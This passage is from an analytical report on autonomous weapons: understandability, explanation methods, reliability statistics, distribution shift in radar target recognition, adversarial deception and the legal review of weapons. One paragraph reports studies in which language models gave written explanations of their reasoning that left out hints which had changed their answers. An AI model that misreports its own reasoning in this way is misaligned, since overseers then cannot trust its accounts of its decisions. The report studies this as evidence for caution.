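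*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) points out that such hidden interactions can also occur between a weapon and systems outside it. A harmless example occurred in 2011 between the pricing software of two Amazon booksellers. One program always set its price slightly below the second's, and the second always set its price about 27 per cent above the first's, which pushed the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million. An army can simulate interactions within its own swarm, but it can't simulate interactions with enemy software it has never seen.

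### How understanding relates to prediction

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities. A system should do what people expect, for reasons they can grasp, but it can have one quality without the other. The five munitions follow rules that anyone can understand, yet their crew would struggle to predict how many will dive. The image classifier with a 99 per cent test score is predictable, but people can't grasp the reasons for its outputs.

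Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone never fails, the people who launch it can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and of a simple program that always gives the same output for the same input. He thinks it matters more whether people can predict what the drone will do if it meets, say, a locked door.

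This seems the right test, and it suggests that understanding is most useful in situations the crew hasn't seen before. A crew that has watched the munition ignore 200 yellow bulldozers can predict that it will ignore the next one, without knowing why. But they can't predict whether it will ignore a bulldozer covered in mud unless they know what the network relies on.

Spazian and colleagues write that understandability also depends on who is trying to understand the system. In 2021 they considered it an open technical problem how to achieve, or even measure, predictability and understandability in complex autonomous systems.

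### Who needs to know what

In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) ask only that users have a "functional understanding" of the weapon, a standard close to the ICRC's. Users should know what will trigger a strike where they plan to use the weapon, and how the limits they set will affect it.

Kayser and Pletsch also quote seven states that argued in 2022 that developers, commanders and operators must all have "a sufficient understanding" of a weapon. What is sufficient differs between these people. In the example of the churned soil:

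- The developer has to discover that the network relies on soil, which takes access to the training pictures and the network itself.
- The legal reviewer has to know enough to ask whether the developer looked for such shortcuts, and to conclude that the munition should not search over farmland.
- The commander has to know about this restriction and find out whether there are ploughed fields in the search area.
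- The operator has to recognise a tractor in a field as a likely mistake and be ready to abort.

Only the developer needs to study the network's numbers, but everyone else depends on what the developer finds and passes on. If the manual gives a 94 per cent accuracy rate and does not mention soil, the commander has no reason to look at a map of the fields.

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders may assume the weapons their state issues to them are lawful, within the limits set out in the accompanying documents. This is sensible, since a commander can't repeat the developer's work before each mission. But if the documents leave something out, even a careful commander can use the weapon dangerously.

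As Pakistan argued, investigators also need to understand the weapon. They need to do so only after an attack, so an explanation that takes a laboratory a month to produce may be good enough for them, though it would not help the operator.

An assessor can test functional understanding by asking crews to predict what the weapon will do. Suppose a crew sees 100 scenes from open roads and 100 from farmland, and the munition would strike something in 60 of each. Anyone who always answers "strike" will score 60 on each set. If the crew scores 92 on the roads and 63 on the farmland, they understand how the munition behaves on roads well but have almost no understanding of how it behaves over farmland. The test doesn't require them to explain anything, and it is harder to bluff than an interview.

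### What explanation methods can show

Developers have tools that are meant to show why a network produced an output. The best known is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that apparently mattered most. When the network identifies a tank, a heatmap that highlights the tracks and gun is reassuring, but one that highlights the soil shows the developer that the network is using a shortcut.

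A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not how the network used them. Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a system assessed a photograph of a dog. One heatmap showed the evidence for a Siberian husky and another showed the evidence for a transverse flute, yet the two looked remarkably similar. An operator who saw only one of them might have found it convincing with either label.

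Some early heatmaps depended very little on what the network had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's values with random numbers and drew the maps again. The network could no longer recognise anything, so the maps should have changed completely. With some methods they barely changed, because those methods mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. Other methods passed, so the experiment is not a reason to dismiss heatmaps in general. It gave developers a quick way to reject bad tools.

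Researchers have more recently tried to trace the computation itself. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its output described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that tracing even a short prompt took a few hours of human effort.

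A second Anthropic study that year put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint led the model to change its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 model 39 per cent. These are language models, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the figures do not carry over to the invented munition's image classifier. They are still a good reason to be wary of any weapon that produces fluent explanations of its own decisions.

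A correct explanation may also fail to help the person who receives it, and experiments disagree on whether explanations help. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Julian Senoner and colleagues tested heatmaps on professionals. Factory workers checked electronic products for defects, and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. All of them saw the AI's assessment, and some also saw a heatmap. The heatmap improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory experiment and by 4.7 points in the medical one.

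Other results are less encouraging. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found no significant benefit from adding explanations.

One possible reason for the difference is that the factory workers and radiologists could check what the heatmap showed them, for example by looking at a scratch it highlighted. An operator with the munition in remote mode might benefit in the same way, by seeing that the highlighted area is soil and declining to confirm the strike. But none of these experiments involved combat, and a heatmap would give the operator one more thing to look at. In the earlier timing example, the operator already needed 12 seconds for a task that allowed eight.

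Wood is sceptical about explanations in combat for similar reasons. A short explanation leaves out factors that may matter, and operators don't have time to read a long one. If no one is supervising the weapon, its explanations are useless during the mission. He also worries that armies will treat explanations as a substitute for long practice with a particular system, and will move crews between systems too freely. He concludes that explanation methods mainly help the people who design and fix weapons. The heatmap experiments suggest he may be a little too pessimistic about operators who have time to check, but he is probably right about search mode.

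In his June 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Boothby expected explainability to improve but said it was unclear how much it had improved so far.

### What Rice's theorem proves

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "gives the output STRIKE for at least one input". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it. Someone might take this as proof that nobody can predict what programs will do, and object that better tools are therefore pointless.

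No checker can always tell whether a program ever outputs STRIKE. Suppose one could. We could then take any other program, P, and write a new program that runs P, discards its results, and then outputs STRIKE. The new program outputs STRIKE exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from establishing what a particular program does. For example, a program whose only instruction is "output STRIKE" is perfectly predictable. The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory, while a weapon's computer has a fixed amount. A network like the invented munition's goes through the same number of steps for each picture, so it will always finish.

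In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They proved mathematically that the networks' advice had certain safety properties for every input within a given range.

Doing this for the munition is hard because it has so many possible inputs and because no one can define the property to be proved. The number of possible 100-by-100-pixel pictures in 256 shades of grey has more than 24,000 digits. Katz and his colleagues could also state their properties in terms of distances, angles and speeds. To prove that the munition will never strike a bus, someone would first have to define in pixels what a bus looks like from every side and in any weather, and no one knows how. These obstacles are a better argument against opaque weapons than Rice's theorem is.

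### Is it enough to know what the weapon hits?

A commander with a good record of what a weapon hits may ask why it matters how the weapon selects its targets. Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that people can always understand software at a higher level, by looking at its purpose, inputs, outputs and outcomes. Wood says that, for simpler autonomous weapons, a soldier who knows when the weapon will and won't work doesn't need to know why.

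In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends a similar view about medicine. He discusses an older ideal in computing, that an expert system should justify its advice. Such a justification needs a model of what causes what and principles for applying it. London objects that medicine often has no such model. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody explained how it relieves pain until John Vane did in 1971. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades and still aren't sure why it works. London thinks careful evidence that a treatment or diagnostic program gives good results can matter more than an explanation.

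An explanation can even do harm if it makes people neglect the results. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning sign of sudden death. The reasoning was easy to follow. But when researchers tested two of the drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. An army that chose a weapon with clear rules and a poor record over an opaque one with a good record could be making the same mistake.

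London's comparison is therefore a serious challenge to anyone who thinks opacity alone makes a weapon unacceptable. But it works less well for weapons than for medicines, mainly because an enemy will try to make a weapon fail. The ICRC cites research in which a few small stickers made an image recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and says the user of a weapon should assume that the enemy will be attempting such tricks constantly. An enemy who notices that the munition dives at churned soil can drag a harrow around an empty barn and cause one munition after another to be wasted on it. If there are people in the barn, they may die. The munition's earlier record would not reveal this weakness if nobody had tried the trick before, but a developer who knew about the soil could have predicted it.

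(Medicine does have one opponent of this sort. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so an old trial becomes a worse guide each year, and laboratories have to keep checking which drugs still work.)

Changed conditions cause errors even without an enemy, as with the classifier tested in a desert and used in snow. Boothby warns in the Lieber Institute article that a system may reach right answers for wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later lead to a disastrous answer. In the tractor example, the munition could score very well on training grounds and paved roads because the soil is a good guide there.

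Doctors also usually find out whether a patient recovers, but a munition's crew may see its video go blank and never learn what it hit, so a bad pattern can continue for much longer before anyone notices. Boothby adds that people can identify and learn from human errors, while errors in an AI system may stay unexplained. Whether they can be explained depends partly on what records are kept. If the munition transmits the picture that triggered its dive, engineers can run it through the network again with the soil removed and see whether the score drops, a test nobody can run on a soldier's memory.

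Knowing the outcomes is enough when they were recorded in conditions like those of the planned attack and the enemy has little chance to exploit the weapon's mistakes. The close-in gun on a ship far from civilian traffic meets this standard. Wood's example of software that flies dogfights between fighter jets probably does too. He thinks such software is almost certainly opaque, but says mistakes about the target are much less likely in dogfights.

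The critics are right that a good record isn't enough over farmland when civilians are present and the enemy has had weeks to study the wreckage. There, the army also needs to know which features the network relies on and what else in the area has them, though it doesn't have to follow the network's calculations. If the developer can't provide that information, the army may still have good grounds to use the munition against a tank column in an empty desert, but not over the farmland.

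## Testing reliability and knowing what tests cannot show

A commander who relies on a weapon's record needs to know how much it proves. Suppose the invented munition has flown 20 test missions without striking anything it shouldn't. That is encouraging, but a munition that fails on one mission in ten would still have a 12 per cent chance of completing all 20 without a failure.

### How many trials support a failure rate

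Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a standard formula for the chance of n trials without a failure. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failure, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers then look for the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5 per cent chance of occurring, and statisticians call it a 95 per cent upper bound. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of trials, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a claim of below 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials don't show that it is.

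One failure in 300 flights raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would need about 475 flights in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 per cent. Repairing the fault does not let them count the other 299 flights as clean, because those flights tested the old software and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

Repairs also tend to bring smaller gains as testing continues. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reproduce data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed faults from a program one at a time. The program failed on about 11 per cent of inputs after two repairs and on 0.26 per cent after three. Three more repairs reduced the rate only to 0.08 per cent. The common faults had shown up early, and the remaining ones took much more testing to find.

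The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. If the invented munition flies 300 times over the same range in one sunny week, past the same 12 vehicles, the later flights mostly repeat the earlier ones. As a test of whether the network confuses tractors with armoured vehicles, 300 flights past the same tractor are closer to one independent trial than to 300.

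Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. A munition that dives into an empty field is wasted, but one that dives at a bus may kill 30 people. An assessor should ask for separate rates for missed targets, strikes on civilian objects and strikes outside the search area, because a combined rate could stay the same while missed targets fell and strikes on civilian objects rose.

### Modes that rarely come up in tests

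Suppose the invented munition enters search mode on one flight in 20 at the test range, where nobody is jamming the radio link. In 300 flights, the testers will see search mode about 15 times. If all 15 searches go well, the upper bound on the failure rate in search mode is about 18 per cent.

A munition that failed in 18 per cent of its searches and never in its other modes would fail on only 0.9 per cent of flights at the range, because it rarely searches there. That is within the bound of 1 per cent for all flights. But if an enemy jammed the link early on every flight, before anyone had picked a target, the same munition would search every time and fail on 18 per cent of flights.

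Testers can solve this by cutting the link on purpose, which lets them force 300 searches in 300 flights instead of the roughly 6,000 needed to see that many by chance. They should vary when they cut it, because always cutting it over the same hill would test the same transition again and again.

The same problem arises with every other condition that matters. If the testers divide 300 forced searches equally among four kinds of terrain, each gets 75 flights, and a clean record on one terrain supports a bound of about 4 per cent. If they also want separate figures for day and night, the bound for each combination is about 8 per cent. They can combine the results if they have good reason to believe that, say, darkness makes no difference to the sensor. Testers therefore need some knowledge of how the system works to plan the tests, even when the tests are meant to replace that knowledge.

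### Failure rates too low to measure

Butler and Finelli wrote about software for aircraft and nuclear reactors, where the reliability requirements are extreme. In their example, a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system would run for about ten billion hours before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

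They conclude that experiments cannot establish such low failure rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that only "relatively modest" claims of reliability are scientifically justifiable.

Butler and Finelli's argument, which critics of autonomous weapons could easily overstate, applies to failure rates below one in ten million per hour. They accept that experiments can measure higher rates. IHL does not state an acceptable rate, but an army would need about 3,000 successful trials to show that its munition struck the wrong thing in fewer than one search in 1,000. That is expensive but possible, particularly with a test version that carries no explosive and can land.

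Very low error rates do matter if testers count errors per picture instead of per flight. Suppose the invented munition's network classifies ten pictures a second for 40 minutes, or 24,000 pictures per flight. Suppose also that a single wrong classification could trigger a strike, and that errors in different pictures are independent. To keep wrong strikes to no more than 1 per cent of flights, the network could make only about one such error in 2.4 million pictures. A score of 99 per cent on a set of still pictures is far from enough to show an error rate that low.

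Designers can require the network to identify a target in several pictures before the munition dives. This helps with brief glitches, but not much when the network misidentifies a particular tractor, because the next 50 pictures show the same tractor. The simplest way to deal with both effects is to test whole flights.

### Comparing weapons with people

The law sets no numerical standard for reliability, so one option is to require a weapon to do better than people. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". This would require rigorous tests to show that an autonomous weapon that attacks moving or unexpected targets performs significantly better than people in similar circumstances.

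Human performance is not a very high standard for a weapon to meet in some of these circumstances. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

A fair comparison needs many trials, though. Suppose crews strike the wrong vehicle in 2 per cent of engagements and the weapon does so in 1 per cent. Testers would need roughly 2,300 engagements by crews and as many by the weapon to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to put the crews under realistic stress, because people who know they are in a trial may take more care than the F-15 pilots did.

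The essay treats strikes on fixed, well-mapped targets as a solved problem. Its example is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which compares the ground below with a stored map and can hit a building from more than 1,000 miles away. But a person has chosen the building, so the missile falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Tomahawk's record is little evidence of how reliably software can work out which vehicle is a tank.

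### The same error rate in different places

Suppose tests have shown that the invented munition's recogniser flags 95 per cent of military vehicles as targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how many vehicles of each kind it encounters.

If a search area contains 10 military vehicles and 500 civilian ones, the recogniser will flag on average 9.5 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so about 34 per cent of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. If the area contains 10 military vehicles and only 20 civilian ones, it will flag on average 9.5 military vehicles and 0.2 civilian ones, so about 2 per cent will be civilian. If the munition meets the vehicles in random order and dives at the first one it flags, these percentages are roughly the chances that it will strike a civilian vehicle.

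The result can change within an hour. If the 10 military vehicles leave the busier area before the munition arrives, the recogniser will still flag about five of the 500 civilian vehicles, and all of its flags will be wrong.

A manufacturer therefore can't state the chance of a wrong strike in the manual. It depends on the two error rates, which testers can measure, and on the number of vehicles of each kind, which the commander has to estimate and which may be little more than a guess. A commander who doesn't know whether there are 20 civilian vehicles in the area or 500 can't work out from the recogniser's test results whether the chance of a wrong strike is closer to one in 50 or one in three.

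Designers can make the recogniser stricter, but it will then miss more targets. Suppose a higher threshold makes it flag only 80 per cent of military vehicles but just 0.1 per cent of civilian ones. In the busier area it would then flag 8 military vehicles and 0.5 civilian ones, so about 6 per cent of its flags would be civilian instead of 34 per cent. But to support a claim that it flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles, testers would have to show it about 3,000 different ones with no false flags.

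### Recognition in new surroundings

The churned-soil shortcut was an invented example, but engineers have known of a similar problem in military radar for more than 20 years. It concerns synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud and builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes as the aircraft moves.

MSTAR, a collection of images of ten military vehicles, is the standard test for recognising vehicles in these pictures. American military researchers made the collection in the 1990s. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it, although the best programs now score close to 99 per cent. Most of the public images come from one grassy location. In the usual test, a network trains on images taken looking down at 17 degrees and then classifies images taken at 15 degrees, so very little changes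 between training and test.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much of a network's score came from the vehicles by blanking out the middle of each image. Only a narrow frame of background remained, both in training and in the test. A network that scored 99.1 per cent on the whole images still named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Something about the ground around each vehicle evidently helps identify it.

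Liu and colleagues made a larger collection to replace MSTAR, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five different scenes. Shaya trained networks on the two simplest scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them around a factory, in a town and in woodland. The percentages of vehicles they named correctly were:

| What the network was given | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
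| Vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |

The network did better with the vehicle alone than with the vehicle in a new scene, so the new backgrounds were misleading it. But even with the vehicle alone, it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, so shortcuts in the background are only part of the problem.

Other networks also scored poorly in new scenes. According to Shaya, the collection's official results for the same change of scene range from 12.9 to 33.6 per cent for networks that use this type of image. He also tested a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images, to see whether that training had taught it to focus on vehicles. It scored 16.8 per cent in new scenes. When the vehicles were removed from the standard test images, it scored four to six points higher than the first network, which suggests that it relied even more on the background.

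The viewing angle also affected accuracy. Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the angles of the images. When the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, the networks named 57 per cent of vehicles correctly on average. This fell to 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. A weapon that searches from a distance and then dives will see the same vehicle from many angles within a few seconds, so tests from one angle would leave out much of the attack.

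In another experiment, the network had examples of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but had seen the remaining ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It correctly identified 9 per cent of the images of those ten, compared with 22.4 per cent when it had seen none of the 40 types from the test angle. It gave nearly 90 per cent of them the name of one of the other 30 types. The network could not answer "unknown", but random guessing would have produced fewer such mistakes. An army that adds pictures of most vehicles to its weapon's library, but leaves out a new type of ambulance, could make the recogniser worse at identifying that ambulance.

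These figures do not estimate how often a weapon would hit civilians. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling tanks from cars, and confusing two kinds of lorry may do no harm if the weapon is looking for tanks. Shaya's paper is also a preprint by one researcher who used few types of network, so other methods may do better. Still, a fall from 97 to 23 per cent on the same vehicle types is large enough that nobody should assume a recogniser's score in one place will hold in another without testing the recogniser there.

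Camera systems can fail in similar ways. In examples shown in the Technology and Society essay, a neural network recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but misidentified them in unusual ones, such as when the bus was on its side. Image recognition has improved since 2019, but overturned vehicles are much more common in war than in most collections of training pictures. According to the essay, engineers did not know how to predict when such mistakes would happen, which makes it hard to choose test scenes that reveal them.

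### An enemy who chooses the conditions

A failure rate is an average over the scenes that the testers used. An enemy does not have to sample scenes fairly.

Suppose the invented munition makes a serious mistake in only one scene out of 1,000, when a tarpaulin hangs over a water tank in a certain way. Three hundred random trials have a 74 per cent chance of missing this. If the enemy discovers the flaw, perhaps by chance, they can hang tarpaulins that way over water tanks all along the front, and the munition will make the mistake every time it flies there.

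Scharre distinguishes two of the ways an enemy can deceive an autonomous system. Spoofing means sending it false data, such as a fake navigation signal. Behavioural hacking means exploiting its predictable reactions to real data. Behavioural hacking creates a conflict for designers, because making a weapon more predictable to its users may also make it easier for an enemy who captures one to work out how to trick it.

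Mistakes of this kind may look nothing like human mistakes. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which image recognition networks identified images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals or everyday objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Those networks are old now, but the experiment shows why testers who only try disguises that would fool a person may miss the ones that fool the software.

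*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists resistance to electronic jamming and to deliberately altered inputs among a radar recogniser's requirements. Armies can test for this by giving specialists a copy of the weapon and asking them to fool it. This is well worth doing because the designers can try to block each trick the specialists find. But the 3/n formula has no equivalent for an opponent who learns. If the specialists find nothing in a month, that shows only that those people could not fool the weapon in that time, while the enemy may have a year and several captured munitions.

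### Identical copies that fail together

Eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. According to Scharre, testing had not revealed how the software would react to the date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. All eight were running the same software, so one flaw could affect them all at the same time, which would be very unlikely with a mechanical fault.

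Suppose an army has 100 copies of the invented munition, and each fails on 1 per cent of flights. If the failures are independent, an average of one munition will fail on each day that all 100 fly, and the chance of more than five failing on the same day is less than one in 1,000. But if the failures come from a software fault triggered only by a rare kind of weather, which occurs on one day in 100, then all 100 munitions will fail on that day and none will fail on the other 99. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but 100 failures on the same day could cause a massacre.

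Ordinary testing might easily miss the weather fault. If the testers fly 300 missions over ten days, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of those days has the rare weather. In that case, they would report 300 clean flights and a failure rate below 1 per cent. But flights on the same day share the same weather, so the 300 flights amount to only ten trials for this fault.

Scharre recommends assessing the damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed at the same time. An army with 100 munitions in the air has to consider the possibility of 100 wrong strikes, even if tests indicate that a wrong strike by any one of them is very unlikely.

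Engineers sometimes try to prevent shared faults by building two or more versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. If two recognisers each misidentified 1 per cent of vehicles, and their errors were independent, both would misidentify the same vehicle only once in 10,000. In an experiment discussed by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of a program, all written to the same specification, on a million inputs. On average each version failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than if their failures had been independent.

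Butler and Finelli report that other researchers got the same result, although people have argued about how far such experiments can be trusted. The result isn't very surprising, since different programmers are likely to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Two recognisers may also learn the same shortcut if they train on the same pictures. A camera and a radar would probably have fewer faults in common than two cameras, but the only way to know how often both are wrong together is to test the pair. Multiplying their separate error rates could give a figure far too low.

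### What developers and governments said in 2026

Reliability is a different question for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, because no one designed them to recognise targets. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, was negotiating with the companies that make these models over what it could use them for.

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive said that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as weapons that take people out of selecting and engaging targets entirely (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He did not object to these weapons in principle, and thought they might one day prove critical for national defence. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of War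 to make the systems more reliable, but that the Department had not accepted.

Some employees of Anthropic's competitors agreed with him. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government* includes a passage, apparently from that brief, saying that the best available systems cannot handle fully autonomous lethal targeting "safely or reliably". The signatories wrote as individual engineers and scientists, not on behalf of their employers.

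OpenAI made its own agreement with the Department at the end of February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that nobody may use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on board, and it provides its models only through the cloud. The contract language it quotes is narrower than this rule. It forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, which leaves open whether that use is allowed where none of them requires it.

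The same contract is the clearest government text on testing from this dispute. Citing the Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, it requires any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment to ensure they perform as intended in realistic environments. It doesn't specify a failure rate or how closely the tests must resemble the place of use, the two things an assessor would most want to know.

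The Department's answer to Anthropic was about who should decide how the models are used, not whether they were reliable. It wanted permission to use them "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which relays a Reuters report, says that officials considered extra rules from companies unnecessary as long as the military complied with American law. A general could agree with Amodei that a model isn't good enough yet and still think that the decision belongs to the military.

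The Department announced deals with seven technology companies in May. At least one of the agreements calls for human oversight of missions in which AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to an unnamed person familiar with it, quoted in AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026).

Developers know their own models well, and a company that turns down military work on these grounds gives up revenue, so their warnings deserve some weight. But Amodei's statement includes no failure rates or tests. It also concerns the models of February 2026, and developers release new ones every few months. The statement is a reason to demand test results before anyone puts a general-purpose model in charge of a weapon. It has little bearing on the close-in gun or on the invented munition's small network, which only classifies pictures.

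### Can simulation, proof and monitoring fill the gaps?

People who think testing is adequate can reply that it includes more than field trials. Engineers can also simulate rare situations, prove some properties mathematically and monitor the weapon after the army starts using it.

Simulation is cheap enough to run thousands of trials, which field tests can't do. Engineers can test the loss of the invented munition's radio link at every second of a 40-minute flight, or send 500 civilian vehicles past it in fog. They also know exactly what is in a simulated scene, so they can tell immediately whether a strike was wrong. For questions about timing, mode changes or how five munitions influence each other, a simulation may be nearly as good as a field test.

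Simulation is much weaker for testing recognition. Three thousand simulated flights without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent only in the simulator. Liu and colleagues note that simulated radar images differ from real ones in the background, the way the target scatters the signal and the grainy noise across the picture. A network can learn from any of these differences. Testers can check for this by recreating some of their real flights in the simulator and comparing the results flight by flight. If the simulated munition fails in the same places as the real one, they have some reason to trust the simulator in similar scenes, but less reason to trust it for places where they have never flown.

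Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, covers every possible input instead of a sample. It can't rule out strikes on buses, because nobody can define a bus in pixels. But engineers may be able to prove that the software never goes from lock-on mode to search mode, or never orders a dive at a point outside the search area. These guarantees are valuable because they hold even if the recogniser is wrong.

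Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it, so an army has to ask for it before the manufacturer writes the software. A proof also holds only if its assumptions are true. For example, a proof that a munition will stay inside its search area assumes that the munition has its correct position. If an enemy sends it false navigation signals, the software could keep to the area on its map while the munition flies over a village outside it.

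Monitoring in service has the great advantage of real conditions. Its main disadvantage is that real people suffer the effects of any failures it discovers. It can also be slow to reveal a problem. If the invented munition strikes wrongly in 2 per cent of searches, there is a 36 per cent chance that the first 50 searches will go well, and by then the army may have sent it to every unit. After each software update, the old record may no longer apply.

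Live supervision can limit the damage in the meantime, if the link works and the operator has enough time. The ICRC considers the ability to supervise, intervene and deactivate an absolute minimum for autonomous weapons, but adds that even this is "no panacea".

Two kinds of monitoring avoid much of the downside. An army can fly the munition without a warhead over places like those where it expects to fight, and record what the software would have struck. This would probably have exposed the software's reliance on churned soil within a few flights over farmland. The weapon can also check the conditions it is operating in. Shaya suggests comparing the angle of each image with the angles in the reference library, and passing the image to a human analyst if the gap for any candidate vehicle is large. In search mode there may be no analyst available, but the designers could make the munition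 hold its fire instead.

A check like this works only for conditions that the weapon can measure and that someone thought to include. The sensor's angle is easy to check because the weapon can measure it. Checking whether a town is unlike any in the training pictures is much harder, and the check will not cover an enemy's new disguise at all. For those cases the army has to test again or keep the weapon away from places where a mistake would hit civilians.

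## Reviewing the weapon and setting limits on its use

In a legal review, reviewers use the evidence about modes, crews, software and failure rates to decide whether the army may have the weapon and what it may do with it. Sweden and the United States both began reviewing new weapons in 1974, three years before Additional Protocol I made such reviews a treaty duty. Sweden's reviewers include lawyers, officers, doctors and engineers. If a design fails the review, they can ask for changes to it or for restrictions on how the armed forces use it. In the United States, lawyers from the armed services conduct the reviews.

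In 2017 Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) collected these and other national procedures in a compendium. Only a small minority of states have publicly described a standing procedure, and joining the Protocol doesn't seem to determine whether a state has one. According to a United Nations transcript, Ukraine told the GGE on 2 September 2026 that some states outside the Protocol have effective reviews while some parties to it have none.

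Reviews usually take place while the army is buying the weapon. According to the description of a SIPRI event in March 2026, listed by UNODA, states also specify during procurement how people and the machine will interact. This is a good time for a lawyer to object, because until the army signs a contract for the invented munition, the designers can still rewrite its lost-link rule in an afternoon. Once 5,000 munitions are in storage, the army would have to modify or scrap all of them to address the same objection.

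### Defining normal use

The reviewer must first find out how the army intends to use the weapon. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, a state judges a weapon by the normal use it expects at the time of the review. It doesn't have to foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon.

Suppose the army describes the invented munition as "a remotely controlled anti-tank weapon with an autonomous backup". The reviewer should send the description back and ask where the munition will fly, who will launch it and how the enemy is likely to respond. Suppose the army answers that its brigades will use the munition over farmland and villages, and that the enemy jams radio links on most days. Because the army expects to lose the link regularly, it can't treat that loss as misuse. Losing the link and using search mode are both part of the munition's normal use, even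 if search mode is labelled a backup.

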